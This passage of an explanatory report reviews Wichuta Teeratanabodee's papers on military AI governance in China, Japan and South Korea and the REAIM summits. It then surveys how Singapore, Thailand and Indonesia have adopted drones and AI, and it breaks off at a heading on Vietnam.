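# Wichuta Teeratanabodee on military AI, and its adoption by Southeast Asian armed forces

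## Who Wichuta Teeratanabodee is, and what military AI covers

Wichuta Teeratanabodee is a researcher in politics and security. As a Senior Analyst at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), a graduate school and think tank in Singapore, she wrote about the rules that armed forces need for new technology, including artificial intelligence. Military AI is software that armed forces use for tasks such as recognising targets, combining data from many sensors or advising commanders. Wichuta (Thai people are usually referred to by their given names) wrote two short papers on it, one in June 2022 about China, Japan and South Korea, and one in March 2023 about an international summit in The Hague. Neither examines Southeast Asian armed forces, so this report relies on other authors for what Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Vietnam have done with military AI.

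### Career and writings

Her earliest published commentaries are about Thailand. According to Fulcrum, the commentary site of Singapore's ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute, which researches Southeast Asia, she was an intern in the institute's Thailand Studies Programme while finishing a master's degree in strategic studies at RSIS. By June 2022 she was a Senior Analyst in RSIS's Military Transformations Programme. She still held that post in July 2023, but by August 2024 she had left it for a doctorate in the University of Cambridge's Department of Politics and International Studies. She was still there in March 2025, according to her latest biography.

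Alongside the defence work she kept writing on Thai politics and Asian protest movements, for instance in Phattharathanasut and Teeratanabodee (2024), *The Fourth Year of the Milk Tea Alliance*, about a movement that began as an online quarrel between Thai and Chinese internet users. Her writings on defence technology and its neighbour, space policy, are these:

- *Military AI Governance in East Asia* (2022), which RSIS published on 23 June, argues that Asian militaries need AI rules of their own and takes China, Japan and South Korea as its cases.
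- RSIS's *Future Conflicts*, a workshop report of January 2023 written with Richard Bitzinger and Michael Raska, asks what the war in Ukraine might mean for future warfare in East Asia.
- *Inaugural Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2023), which RSIS published on 23 March, criticises the document that came out of the Hague summit and proposes changes for the next one.
- *Japan Can Be a World Leader in Cleaning Up Space Junk* (2023) appeared in the South China Morning Post on 9 July and at RSIS three days later, and makes the case for Japanese leadership on orbital debris.
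- RSIS's *Public-Private Partnerships for Outer Space* (2024), of 15 August, deals with the gap between companies' growing part in military space activity and the laws that cover it.
- *Public-Private Partnerships in Outer Space* (2025), an RSIS working paper of 24 March, compares such partnerships in the United States, the United Kingdom, Russia, Japan, India and China.

Half of this work is about space. Southeast Asia comes up once in the two AI papers, where the 2023 paper lists Singapore among the states that endorsed the summit's document. The workshop report is more relevant to the region, since one of its questions was what militaries in Northeast and Southeast Asia might learn from Ukraine. The two-day workshop, held in November 2022, had five panels, including one on Southeast Asia with speakers on Malaysia, Indonesia and Vietnam. But RSIS's short account of the event, *Future Conflicts*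 (2022), lists that panel's topics as the great powers' part in defence modernisation, the war's effect on military planning, and the South China Sea. It mentions AI under the Northeast Asia panel and again among the audience's questions. None of this really counts as research by Wichuta on how Southeast Asian forces use AI.

The March 2023 paper's complaint about vague language applies to most talk of military AI. The Netherlands and South Korea had convened the summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) that February. RSIS's *The REAIM Summit* records that Wichuta sat on a panel about AI in defence innovation and helped lead a workshop on governance. More than 50 states endorsed the closing "Call to Action", which Wichuta thought had few concrete plans. It invited states to draw up national strategies but set no requirements that anyone could later check. She also objected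 that companies and civil society groups had no part in drafting the document, although it stressed their importance.

Her other objection was that the document treated military AI as one thing. Armed forces use AI for transport and supply, for advising commanders and, at the extreme, in what campaigners call killer robots. The danger to civilians differs enormously among these uses, so rules for the weapons should differ from rules for the supply software. She wanted the next summit to work through scenarios, sorting uses by how contentious and autonomous they are and what they could do to civilians. She also wanted states to return with national or regional roadmaps that the summit could follow up.

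Three years later, support for the summits had fallen. RSIS (2026) reported that 40 states had endorsed the outcome of the third summit, held in Spain in February 2026, compared with more than 60 for the second. China and the United States did not endorse it. The same commentary concluded that any further summit would have to move beyond outcome documents, which is close to what Wichuta had asked for. It is unclear whether her remedy would have kept more states involved. Commitments that others can track are harder for states to sign than invitations, so firmer wording might have reduced the number of signatures sooner.

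### What makes armed forces adopt AI

Wichuta's papers are part of the work of the Military Transformations Programme, which RSIS founded in 2003 to study how armed forces develop, adopt and use disruptive technologies. RSIS's *Military Transformations Programme* page lists its priorities as new kinds of weapons and equipment out to about 2040, the competition between militaries that these contribute to, and the rules and norms that might restrain them. Wichuta worked on the rules and norms. Her colleagues covered other topics, including some that her papers leave out. Raska, for example, wrote a book chapter on defence AI in Singapore, published in 2024.

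The programme's main book on the subject is Raska and Bitzinger's *The AI Wave in Defence Innovation* (2023), which grew out of a 2021 RSIS conference on AI. Its introduction opens with three questions: how selected modern armies are trying to fit AI into their modernisation, what the strategic impact is, and what variables influence whether armed forces adopt it. The third question matters most for Southeast Asia. Adoption here means taking a technology into regular service, with trained people, doctrine (the agreed way of using it) and maintenance. Many armed forces can announce a project or run a trial, but fewer reach the point where ordinary units rely on the technology in their daily work.

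The 2023 Call to Action, in Wichuta's summary, warns that a military that adopts AI too late may be at a disadvantage against its rivals, while adopting it too early, without enough research and testing, may cause unintended harm. A guest column in the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *ASEAN Bulletin Issue 5* (2025) put defence spending in Southeast Asia at around 2 to 3 percent of GDP, called this modest beside Northeast Asia's, and noted that Southeast Asian governments must weigh defence against other social and economic needs. That is a reason for caution in applying findings from Northeast Asia to Southeast Asia. The book's cases are major and middle powers, and what drives adoption in Beijing or Seoul may be weak or absent in a navy with a fraction of the budget.

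### One drone, four ways of using it

The terms used in military AI are hard to define, so an example helps clarify them. A navy might send a drone to watch a stretch of sea for smugglers and illegal fishing.

A drone is an uncrewed system, meaning an aircraft, vessel or vehicle with no one aboard, and it need not use AI. In the simplest arrangement, a pilot in a control room ashore steers it over a radio link while a colleague watches the camera picture.

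The crew can also enter a list of coordinates before take-off. The autopilot then reads the drone's position from satellite navigation, works out the heading to the next point, corrects for wind, and repeats this until the drone is home. This gives the drone some autonomy, which is the degree to which a system carries out a task without a human directing each step. A system can be autonomous in one task but not another. This drone navigates by itself, but someone must still watch the video to find a ship. Such an autopilot does not need AI, because it can run on control rules that engineers wrote by hand. A more ambitious one might use machine learning, where software derives its rules from examples, to stay on course when someone jams the satellite signal.

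The third version is hard to do without AI. A drone that stays up for twenty hours produces more video than a crew can watch attentively. Software trained on a large collection of ship pictures can mark each vessel, estimate its type, and compare the result with the identification signals that ships broadcast by radio. A vessel goes to the top of the operator's list if it appears on camera but broadcasts nothing, or if it broadcasts as a cargo ship but looks like a trawler. The operator then decides whether to send a patrol boat. Software like this, which analyses data and recommends actions while a human decides, is called a decision-support system. Wichuta's 2022 paper mentions a similar real project, which Japan's defence acquisition agency was reportedly developing with Hitachi, to compare data from ships and satellites and pick out suspicious vessels in Japanese territorial waters.

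Such software can do harm even when a human makes the decision, because the operator mostly chooses among the ships it has listed. Many small fishing boats carry no transmitter. If the software flags every boat that isn't transmitting, the operator gets too many alarms to check, and if someone raises the threshold to reduce them, the software may miss a smuggler.

In the last version, the drone is armed. The crew sends it to an area with a description of what to attack, such as a class of fast attack boat, and the same recognition software picks out a match and fires. The drone is now an autonomous weapon system, meaning a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. States dispute this definition, partly because they can disagree about what counts as human control. If the operator's screen showed the chosen boat and allowed five seconds to cancel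 the shot, one government could call that human control, while another could call it a formality because nobody can identify a boat properly in that time.

The fourth drone needs very little technology that the third lacks, and their recognition software may be identical, but the fourth sends that software's output to a weapon instead of a person. This is why Wichuta's demand for separate rules for separate uses makes sense even where the aircraft is the same. Liu (2025), an Associate Research Fellow in the same RSIS programme, wrote that drone technology is generally regarded as the precursor of lethal autonomous weapons, because both depend on sensors, navigation and robotics. That seems right about the components, but it is less useful for predicting whether a particular navy will adopt such weapons, since someone still has to decide to let the software fire, and a navy can keep its drones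 under manual control for as long as it likes.

### Buying drones and adopting AI

Suppose the navy in the example buys ten drones. If pilots steer them by hand, the navy has gained uncrewed systems but no AI. If the drones follow their own routes, it has also gained some autonomy, but perhaps still no AI. The purchase would clearly count as military AI only if it included the ship-flagging software. A report that gives only the number of drones and the price doesn't establish whether the navy bought military AI, and neither does calling the drones "AI-enabled" without saying what the AI does.

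Once the software is aboard, the navy has bought AI but not yet adopted it. Operators have to learn how often the flags are wrong, and in what conditions (haze, rough water, a crowded anchorage). The navy also needs written rules on who receives an alert at night and what a patrol boat may do in response. If the makers trained the software on pictures of European shipping, it may misread the wooden boats common in the navy's own waters, and technicians will then need local pictures and the skill to retrain it. If a navy skips this work, its crews may well ignore the flags and watch the video as they did before.

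A headquarters can also use AI daily without owning any drones, for example to sort ship-tracking data or to predict which engines will soon need parts. Counting drones can therefore overstate or understate a force's use of AI. Better evidence would be a named unit that uses a named system for a stated task, with people trained to run it. Such evidence is much harder to find because armed forces have good reasons to keep those details secret.

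### ASEAN and its defence ministers

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) is an organisation of eleven states that works by consensus, so in practice it can do only what its most reluctant member will accept. Its main defence forum is the ASEAN Defence Ministers' Meeting (ADMM), where the members' ministers agree on statements and on joint activities such as exercises. ASEAN commands no forces, has no military headquarters, and does not oblige its members to defend one another. In February 2025 the ministers adopted a joint statement on AI in defence, as Abdul Rahman (2025) discusses in *Harnessing Emerging Technologies in Defence*. The statement did not require any navy in the region to change how it flies its drones, which remained a decision for each government.

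## The 2022 paper: AI rules for the militaries of China, Japan and South Korea

Wichuta's June 2022 paper, *Military AI Governance in East Asia*, starts from the premise that China, Japan and South Korea were acquiring military AI faster than they were making rules for it. Their existing rules came mostly from civilian bodies and dealt with civilian uses. Wichuta thought the armed forces needed clearer rules, in particular on the role of humans, the level of autonomy and the accuracy of the systems.

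### The three countries in 2022

China wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, and its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), were pursuing "intelligentisation", their term for AI-based modernisation. Yet Wichuta found that the internet regulator, a research academy for information technology and the science ministry were leading China's work on AI rules. In October 2021 the science ministry published ethical norms with six basic requirements, which cover matters such as privacy and whether people can control and trust a system. Two months later China submitted a position paper on military AI to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons. Wichuta called this China's first step towards regulating military AI.

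Japan's defence ministry counted AI among its "game-changing technologies". Wichuta's main example of what it was building was the ship-identification project with Hitachi. Rule-making was slow even for civilian AI. The economy ministry published Japan's first complete report on AI governance only in January 2022, and the report did not discuss defence. But Wichuta saw promise in how the ministry produced it, with large contributions from the public and from experts in business, universities and law.

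South Korea had gone furthest in deploying military robots. It had been developing a sentry robot with a machine gun since 2006, and several stood along the demilitarised zone (DMZ) that separates it from North Korea. Its army also planned to start testing, by 2024, a combat system in which AI-powered drones would help with battlefield decisions. In 2019, South Korean government institutions launched AI ethics principles that cover seven subjects, including safety and responsibility, but do not mention the military. Wichuta found this omission concerning because "killer sentries" were already on the border.

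### Preventing harm and gaining an advantage

Wichuta wants rules for military AI partly because they could prevent harm. Her hypothetical example is a fully autonomous weapon that fires indiscriminately and endangers civilians. The paper describes no accident or mistaken attack in any of the three countries, and it gives no evidence of how likely such harm is or how much written rules would reduce it.

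She also argues that states can benefit from making rules. A government that helps set international standards leaves fewer gaps for adversaries to exploit. She thinks China needs other states to recognise its values and concerns in a field where the United States and western Europe are prominent. She expects Japan and South Korea to gain defence cooperation with like-minded countries, with ethical and reliable systems as a first step. The paper does not name any partner that had asked for such rules or any joint project that had suffered without them.

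Later evidence on cooperation is mixed. The Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* (2025) reviews American, French and British policies and suggests a US Defense Department toolkit for checking AI systems, which should help Japan and the United States assess each other's equipment. Choi (2026), in *South Korean Military-AI Integration*, recommends that Seoul and Washington agree on shared protocols as AI enters their combined command. But matching rules may not be enough. According to Adnkronos' *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use* (2026), a Japanese defence official warned in September 2026 that cooperation with the United States could become difficult because he or she feared that Japan's forces would not keep up with a US military that was using AI to select targets in its fighting with Iran.

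To prevent harm, a state has to restrain its own forces, but it can try to shape international standards just by making proposals to other governments, without changing anything at home.

### China's position paper

China's paper is mostly a proposal of this kind. *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2021) raises concerns about strategic security, rules on governance and ethics. China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, told Xinhua (2021) that it was the country's first proposal to regulate military uses of AI. Wichuta's "first step" is therefore accurate for military AI as a whole, but China had already addressed autonomous weapons in *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation*, written for the convention's previous review conference.

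The 2021 paper does not refute Wichuta's claim that AI governance stayed civilian, because she wrote "primarily", which allows for an exception. The paper is probably not much of an exception anyway, since it is addressed to other states and contains no orders for Chinese commanders or weapons engineers. The Next Web's *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021) made a similar objection in rather scornful terms.

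The diplomats may also not have been speaking for the armed forces. At a workshop described in Seow (2026), *AI's Impact on China's Security Strategy and Asian Regional Security*, the researcher Zhang Qiaochu said that China's foreign ministry wants the country to look like a responsible power that supports AI governance, while the defence ministry is reluctant to discuss arms control for military AI. Zhang added that China prefers flexible rules because it worries that binding ones could hold back its military AI during its rivalry with the United States. If Zhang is right, Wichuta was correct that standard-setting matters to Beijing, but that interest does not imply strict rules for the PLA.

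China has since repeated its position several times. A working paper from China (2022) urged countries to ensure that their weapon systems comply with the laws of war, and China (2025) restated that principle for military AI. In March 2026, defence ministry spokesperson Jiang Bin said that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). Jiang was answering a question about reported US demands that American companies allow unrestricted military use of their AI, so he was probably also criticising the United States. The PLA's newspaper also says that human commanders keep the final authority, although Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, doubts that they will keep it.

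None of these statements is a regulation. The PLA may have internal rules on AI that outsiders cannot see, since it has recently withheld the full text of its regulations, as the Jamestown Foundation's *CMC Reshapes PLA Political Work System* notes. The other half of Wichuta's premise is also hard to check for China. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, concludes that nobody can accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI. China's detailed public rules on AI are still civilian. In July 2026 it introduced new measures on AI ethics, AI agents and human-like AI, which Zhao, in *China's new AI rules*, describes as part of a move from broad principles to detailed rules.

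### Laws that apply without mentioning AI

International law covers a country's military AI even if the country has no document on it. The laws of war prohibit indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, so using the autonomous weapon in Wichuta's example for such attacks would already have been unlawful in 2022. All three countries have also joined the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, and its Article 36 requires them to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law. In 2019 government experts meeting under the UN weapons convention adopted guiding principles that apply the laws of war to lethal autonomous weapons and keep humans responsible for them. Wichuta's paper mentions none of this, which makes the gap in the rules look wider than it was.

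But while these general rules require an attacker to distinguish a warship from a fishing boat, they don't specify how many mistakes recognition software may make in testing or how to stop a tired operator from trusting it too much. Legal review is also difficult in practice, because software that passes a test in one sea may do badly in another. Wichuta's argument is therefore more convincing as a case for special testing and training procedures than as a case for banning weapons that the law already forbids.

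### Japan's guideline of 2025

Japan has since written procedures of this sort. Its defence ministry issued its first AI policy in July 2024, with seven priorities that, according to The Decoder, include target detection, intelligence work and uncrewed systems. The guideline on research and development followed on 6 June 2025. In the ministry's *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani on Friday, June 6, 2025* (2025), the minister said the guideline was meant to manage risk across the ministry's research programmes and to let companies know in advance what the ministry would expect of them. The second aim is a commercial reason for military rules that Wichuta had not raised.

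The guideline applies to machine-learning software in equipment under development. The ministry first determines whether the AI's output affects any destructive function of the system. If it does not, the project counts as low-risk, and the office running it mostly checks its own work.

If the output does affect a destructive function, the project faces a legal and policy review before it begins. The reviewers, who include legal experts, ask whether the planned weapon could distinguish military targets from civilians and whether its use would comply with international and Japanese law. They also reject any lethal autonomous weapon that would operate with no human involvement. The ministry cancels any project that fails the review. Projects that pass count as high-risk, and AI specialists examine them at several later stages, such as before they approve the design and before testing starts.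 Among other things, they check that the operator has a clear role, that the design discourages excessive reliance on the AI, and that a safety mechanism can limit a malfunction.

A drone that chose a boat and fired on it with no human involved would fail the legal and policy review. The ship-identification system that Wichuta described would probably count as low-risk, provided it only showed people which vessels looked suspicious. Its own project office would then judge whether it flagged too many innocent fishing boats. Leaving that judgement to the project office seems a reasonable way to save effort, although a patrol crew could still act on a bad recommendation.

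The guideline has other weaknesses. It covers research and development but not how units use a finished system in operations. It requires "an appropriate level of human judgment" but does not say how to measure what is appropriate. The Japan Times pointed out that ministry officials do the screening, which makes it hard for the screening to be objective, and that much depends on how much data companies disclose. Even so, the guideline means that Wichuta's 2022 finding that Japan's AI rules left out defence no longer holds.

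### How autonomous were the sentry robots?

Japan's procedure would have required a legal and policy review for an armed sentry robot whose AI helped to aim or fire its gun. It is harder to establish how much South Korea's robots did by themselves. Wichuta wrote that the robot "was reported to have the ability to act autonomously", which could mean that it spotted and tracked people, warned them, or shot at them. Tracking and warning alone would not make it an autonomous weapon system. It might also have had an automatic mode that soldiers never switched on.

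The paper does not specify which of these the reports meant, or how the units on the border had configured their machines. The phrase "killer sentries" is therefore stronger than the paper's evidence justifies. The paper does support the claim that South Korea installed several armed robots with some reported capacity for autonomy, which is still a fair reason to ask what rules governed them.

The use of AI for surveillance on the border is better documented. The paper describes a 2021 plan for rail-mounted robots that would look for suspicious movements with cameras and sensors. By 2026, according to Choi, front-line units such as the 22nd Infantry Division were using AI to analyse surveillance footage. Surveillance systems can be dangerous even when they are unarmed. Choi warns that imperfect AI could lead to misinterpretation and unintended escalation, and that faster decisions leave less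 time to communicate with the other side. But Choi also thinks accurate monitoring of the DMZ could reduce false alerts, so the effect depends a lot on how well the software works.

### South Korea's unfinished law

South Korea stated principles for military AI in a 2025 submission to the UN. It said that humans remain responsible for what military AI does and cannot transfer this responsibility to machines, and it called for human judgement and control over the use of force. The submission expressly leaves aside lethal autonomous weapons, so it does not settle what a sentry robot may do. South Korea also said that legally binding international rules would be premature.

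South Korea's general AI law, the AI Basic Act, excludes defence. On 27 January 2026, 33 lawmakers from the ruling party and the largest opposition party submitted a separate bill for defence AI. According to the summary of their proposal in MLex's *Law to govern AI in defense sector proposed in South Korea* (2026), no separate legal basis existed for systematically regulating the development, operation and safety of defence AI. This is close to what Wichuta had found almost four years earlier.

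The law was meant to pass by the middle of 2026, but on 7 October the defence ministry told parliament that it was still seeking enactment before the end of the year, according to the Korean news report *국방부, '핵추진잠수함 특별법'·대미 협의 본격화…연내 국방인공지능법 제정* (이, 2026). The science ministry published new national AI ethics principles in August 2026, but *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (The Korea Times, 2026) describes them as non-binding guidance for industry and everyday life.

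The defence ministry has been quicker to create offices and spend money. It set up a high-level committee on data and AI in 2024, and added a planning bureau for defence AI and a deputy minister in January 2026. Choi reports that its 2026 budget for AI in areas such as command, intelligence analysis and target identification was 142.7 billion won, four times the previous year's amount. South Korea also plans to use a command system with AI decision support for operations with US forces by 2029. Of the three countries, South Korea now fits Wichuta's premise best.

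Japan has written a more detailed procedure than South Korea but has been slower to adopt the technology. At the workshop that Seow recorded, Brian Waidelich of the Center for Naval Analyses, a US research organisation, said South Korea leads because its military decision-making is more centralised, it sets firmer targets, it tries equipment in demonstration units before wider deployment, and its society is less cautious about military technology than Japan's. Japan's caution may have produced both the slower adoption and the more careful rules, so the comparison is not good evidence that writing rules slows a military down.

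## What Southeast Asian armed forces have adopted, 2022 to 2026

Organisation explains much of the difference between Southeast Asian armed forces, and it also seems to be part of the reason for South Korea's lead over Japan. Of Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Vietnam, only Singapore has publicly shown specific military AI systems in use, mostly in exercises. Thailand has recent experience of drone warfare, but little of the evidence about it concerns AI, and there is even less evidence for Indonesia and Vietnam. This evidence comes from authors other than Wichuta.

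### Money, talent, data and organisation

To adopt AI, an armed force needs money, engineers, data from the places where it operates, and commanders who will change how their units work once the software arrives. In the doctoral thesis *Exploring the Disruptive Impact of Lethal Autonomous Weapon System Diffusion*, Wyatt (2020) examined such conditions in Indonesia and Singapore to assess how well each country could adopt autonomous weapons once another state had demonstrated them. The thesis predates the current generation of AI, so it is mainly useful for its history and for forecasts that readers can check against later events.

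Wyatt compared the threats the two countries face, their resources, the public's attitude to military innovation, and their forces' ability to reorganise and to learn new ways of fighting. Wyatt judged the ability to reorganise by three tests from the political scientist Michael Horowitz: what a force regards as its main task, how much it invests in experiments, and how old the organisation is. Horowitz had argued that a strict, narrow idea of the task can limit innovation. Wyatt thought the opposite was true of Singapore, whose armed forces see using technology to make up for a small population as part of their task.

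Miguel Alberto Gomez, in the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy column mentioned earlier, divides the obstacles in Southeast Asia into technological, organisational and individual ones. The main technological obstacle is a shortage of expertise in computing and data. A force can buy finished products instead, but commercial developers may have designed them with different goals, and doubts about the supply chain may lead officers to stop using them. Products from several suppliers may also behave unpredictably together if the buyer knows little about their design.

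Gomez expects inertia within organisations, competition between departments and resistance from people who think AI threatens their interests. Operators may distrust the software's recommendations, or trust them too readily because they are used to AI in civilian life. Politicians who lack technical knowledge may believe exaggerated claims about AI and make poor decisions.

All of this is plausible, but the column gives no example of a Southeast Asian force that ran into these problems, so it is hard to know which matters most. Some also need opposite remedies. An instructor can't simply teach a patrol crew to trust software that flags suspicious ships, because a crew that trusts it too much will stop checking the video.

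### Defence spending

Money is the easiest of these conditions to compare, but Gomez's regional figure of 2 to 3 percent of GDP is misleading. According to BISI's *Drone Warfare and Escalation Risks on the Thailand - Cambodia Border*, Thailand's 2025 defence budget was about US$5.9 billion. That is only about 1 percent of its GDP, which is more than US$500 billion. Singapore fits the range better, since Wyatt's figures for 2018 imply a budget of about US$10.8 billion, or close to 3 percent of GDP.

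Indonesia has usually spent less than 1 percent of GDP on defence. Vietnam rarely publishes its defence budget, so outsiders have to estimate it, and the four countries can't really be compared like for like. But Indonesia has by far the region's largest economy, so an average weighted by economic size almost certainly falls below 2 percent. The contrast with Northeast Asia is also mostly in absolute spending, because South Korea itself spends between 2 and 3 percent of GDP.

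Total defence spending is only a rough guide to AI spending. In Singapore's 2018 defence budget, personnel took about 49 percent, and maintaining and upgrading existing equipment took another 25 percent. Research and development received about US$340 million, according to Wyatt. That is far less than personnel received, but it equals about 6 percent of Thailand's entire 2025 defence budget.

### Singapore

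Singapore has planned its military modernisation from the top down. According to Wyatt, the armed forces began their previous overhaul by buying equipment and forming new units, then set up commands for a wider range of operations, and then revised careers and training. They could draw on several research bodies. DSO National Laboratories employed more than 1,500 engineers and scientists, and opened a robotics laboratory for ground vehicles and aircraft that could work together without relying heavily on operators. The Defence Science and Technology Agency (DSTA) managed development and purchases, and added a laboratory for analytics and AI in 2017. A more secretive directorate studied future ways of fighting.

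Singaporeans often called this research community the "fourth service" of the armed forces. In 2022 the country formally created a fourth service, the Digital and Intelligence Service, with the same standing as the army, navy and air force. In a February 2025 speech, Singapore's defence minister named the use of new technology, "particularly AI", across military operations as one of the service's main priorities (Singapore's defence ministry, MINDEF, 2025). The minister also mentioned a 2024 agreement with the United States on defence innovation.

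The new service still needed engineers. In May 2023 it planned to train its workforce through the courses and apprenticeships of AI Singapore, a national programme, Tech Wire Asia reported. It also wanted help applying large language models and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. The Singapore Armed Forces have long been short of people. In Stomp's *SAF looking to AI to reduce training risks, says Ng Eng Hen*, Ng, a long-serving defence minister, traced the military's reliance on technology to Goh Keng Swee, the first defence minister, who had too few soldiers.

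The best-documented Singaporean system analyses video from the Heron 1, a surveillance drone that DSTA bought from Israel and fitted with a better data link. DSTA developed software that finds and marks still and moving targets in the video. Another program predicts where a moving target will go next, based on its speed, the terrain and its possible routes. Planners decide what to do about a target. The air force first used the detection software in a war game during Exercise Forging Sabre in Idaho, according to Shephard Media's *Singapore employs more AI in air force command post*.

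Gomez writes that Singapore later unveiled an AI-based decision-support system at Forging Sabre in 2024. Both systems have therefore at least reached testing, but this doesn't establish that ordinary units rely on them outside the exercise. Software tested in Idaho's dry, open country may also need retraining on images from Singapore's crowded tropical surroundings.

DSTA has also launched Gaia, a generative AI assistant for operational and administrative tasks, according to The Defense Post's *Singapore Pushes Modern Warfare Preparation With AI and Gaming Tech*. Gaia may be closer to everyday use than anything in the exercises, though probably mostly for office work. In the same effort, DSTA is working with the gaming company Razer on familiar controllers that help people steer robots and drones, which doesn't require AI.

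The clearest case of regular adoption is Singapore's drone training, which is also mainly about human operators. Since July 2025, every recruit in basic military training has learned to operate and counter drones, according to RSIS's *How to Train a Drone Warrior, with Lessons from Ukraine* (2025). Few changes reach so many soldiers so quickly in a conscript force. *Southeast Asia's Counter-drone Efforts* (2026) notes that Singapore has also set up a group to develop and operate defences against drones. Recruits who can fly a small drone won't necessarily understand AI, but they will have some sense of what a drone's camera can and can't see. That should help if they later have to judge the results recognition software produces from the footage.

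The same RSIS commentary questions Singapore's whole approach. It argues that innovation in Ukraine spread through networks of inventive practitioners who adapted as they fought, rather than through orders from above. Singapore's difficulty is building that habit into an organisation accustomed to planning. Wyatt, by contrast, saw Singapore's careful planning as a strength. Both may be right, since central planning works well for funding laboratories but poorly for finding practical faults, such as a drone antenna that fails in the rain. Singapore has fought no recent war that could settle the question.

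Singapore has ordered Multi-Role Combat Vessels, large warships that will launch and control uncrewed aircraft and boats. The shipyard is due to deliver the first in 2028, so the navy has not yet adopted them. How much the ships use AI will depend on how much of the drones' work their crews hand over to software.

Wyatt predicted that Singapore would not buy lethal or openly offensive autonomous weapons unless its rivals did so first, and would prefer supervised systems for patrol and deterrence. The systems Singapore has shown since then fit the forecast, but this is fairly weak evidence, because a government that bought such weapons might keep quiet about them.

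### Thailand

Thailand owned many kinds of drone before its 2025 fighting with Cambodia. Mitzer and Oliemans (2022), who compile lists of military equipment largely from photographs, recorded Israeli surveillance drones in the army from 2001 and the air force from 2011. The navy ordered the larger Hermes 900 in 2022. Thai organisations also built drones, including the MARCUS-B, which takes off vertically and which the navy wanted for its aircraft carrier. Their list shows which types Thailand had or was buying, but not how many it had, how often they flew or whether any used AI.

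The Thai air force's organisation was less ready than its equipment. Chiang (2023), a lieutenant colonel writing at the air force's staff college, concluded that the service had yet to deal with some key considerations in adopting new technology, and proposed a framework for doing so. The problem soon became urgent because of the fighting.

The most serious hostilities between Cambodia and Thailand lasted from 28 May to 26 October 2025 and ended with a peace accord in Kuala Lumpur, but further clashes followed in December. BISI argues that Cambodia turned to drones because it was much weaker and they were a cheap way to hurt a better-equipped army. Cambodia's defence budget was about US$860 million, less than a sixth of Thailand's.

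In *Southeast Asia Can't Afford to Sit Out the "Killer Robots" Debate*, Liu (2025) notes that the conflict involved armed drones but distinguishes these from autonomous weapons. This matters because readers can easily mistake reports of the fighting for reports of AI at war.

The Nation's *The growing threat of drones in the Thai-Cambodian conflict* reports a warning from Thai intelligence that Cambodia's Chinese drones might let it control a large swarm through a single navigation system. This is the nearest thing to a claim about autonomy. Such a swarm would require some autonomy, though not necessarily AI. The warning is not evidence that Cambodia had launched one.

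The same article describes Thai shortages of drones, counter-drone systems and trained operators, and calls for urgent training in drone warfare. The cabinet had approved new Gripen fighter jets but no drones. This could be an example of the inertia that Gomez expects, with money going to familiar equipment. It may also just reflect timing, since air forces plan fighter purchases many years ahead and Thailand would have needed to replace old jets even without a border war.

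By January 2026 Thailand's armed forces were reviewing their entire procurement plan for the 2027 budget year. The Nation's *Full-scale drone war* (2026) reports a major shift towards drones, counter-drone systems and domestic production. But the forces were still drafting their drone doctrine, so they were choosing equipment before deciding how to use it. This may be unavoidable in wartime, and it can help units learn what they need by trying things. However, each service might buy its own drones, and the new doctrine would then have to fit whatever they own. The 2027 budget year began only in October 2026, so much of what the forces wanted has not yet reached units.

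Thai work on AI itself is at an earlier stage. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Race*, Bunnag, of the state-run Defence Technology Institute, discusses the opportunities that competition between China and the United States might open for Thailand. Thairath Online reports that Thai start-ups and hobbyists are skilled in programming flight controls and in AI image processing, which a drone could use to recognise a target. It also warns that building a combat drone is easier than getting it to its target while an enemy interferes with its GPS signal.

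Jamming is probably the strongest reason for Thailand to move from remote control to AI. An enemy can jam the radio link, so the pilot loses control of the drone, or jam satellite navigation, so a simple autopilot can't tell where it is. A drone can get around both problems if it compares what its camera sees with a stored map, or follows a target that the pilot chose before the link failed. Because such a drone does more by itself, the pilot has less chance to stop a mistake. The border fighting gives Thai engineers a practical reason to add autonomy, but there is no public confirmation that Thai units regularly use an AI system of this kind.

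### Indonesia

Indonesia has clear reasons to use drones. It has thousands of islands to watch, and its patrol vessels meet foreign ships at close range near the Natuna Islands, at the southern end of the South China Sea. Its air force already flies Chinese CH-4 drones, which crews steer from the ground.

There is much less evidence about AI. Gomez writes that Indonesia, like the Philippines, has signalled an interest in acquiring autonomous weapons, but does not name a weapon or a contract. A government may signal interest just to impress a neighbour or get better terms from a supplier. *Southeast Asia's Counter-drone Efforts* reports that Indonesia is also pursuing defence cooperation with China Aerospace Long-March International, an arms exporter, and counts this among the region's efforts to stop drones. Counter-drone equipment may use AI to tell a drone from a bird, or may only detect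 and jam radio signals, so the talks alone do not show that Indonesia is seeking AI.

In *At Malaysia's arms bazaar, drone dealers chase Southeast Asian market share*, Sipalan reported from a 2026 exhibition in Kuala Lumpur where dealers described drone warfare as the future. Dealers have reasons to make adoption sound close. The article links the interest of the region's defence ministries to the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East. That interest is real, but a crowded stand at an arms fair is weak evidence of what a ministry will buy, and weaker evidence of what its soldiers will use.

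Wyatt found that Singapore's government and military agreed more than Indonesia's did on the importance of new technology to the armed forces' main work. This organisational difference may matter more than the equipment. A minister can buy a system without that agreement, but trained crews and yearly maintenance money are harder to find if the generals have other priorities.

Wyatt also expected Indonesia to close the gap in defence spending with Singapore, and cited a forecast that if either country tried to adopt autonomous weapons, the other would quickly try too. If the forecast is right, even vague Indonesian interest could influence Singapore's plans. So far there is no public sign of such a race. Singapore's lead in AI has much to do with its shortage of people, and it would probably have built decision-support software whatever Indonesia did.

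### Vietnam

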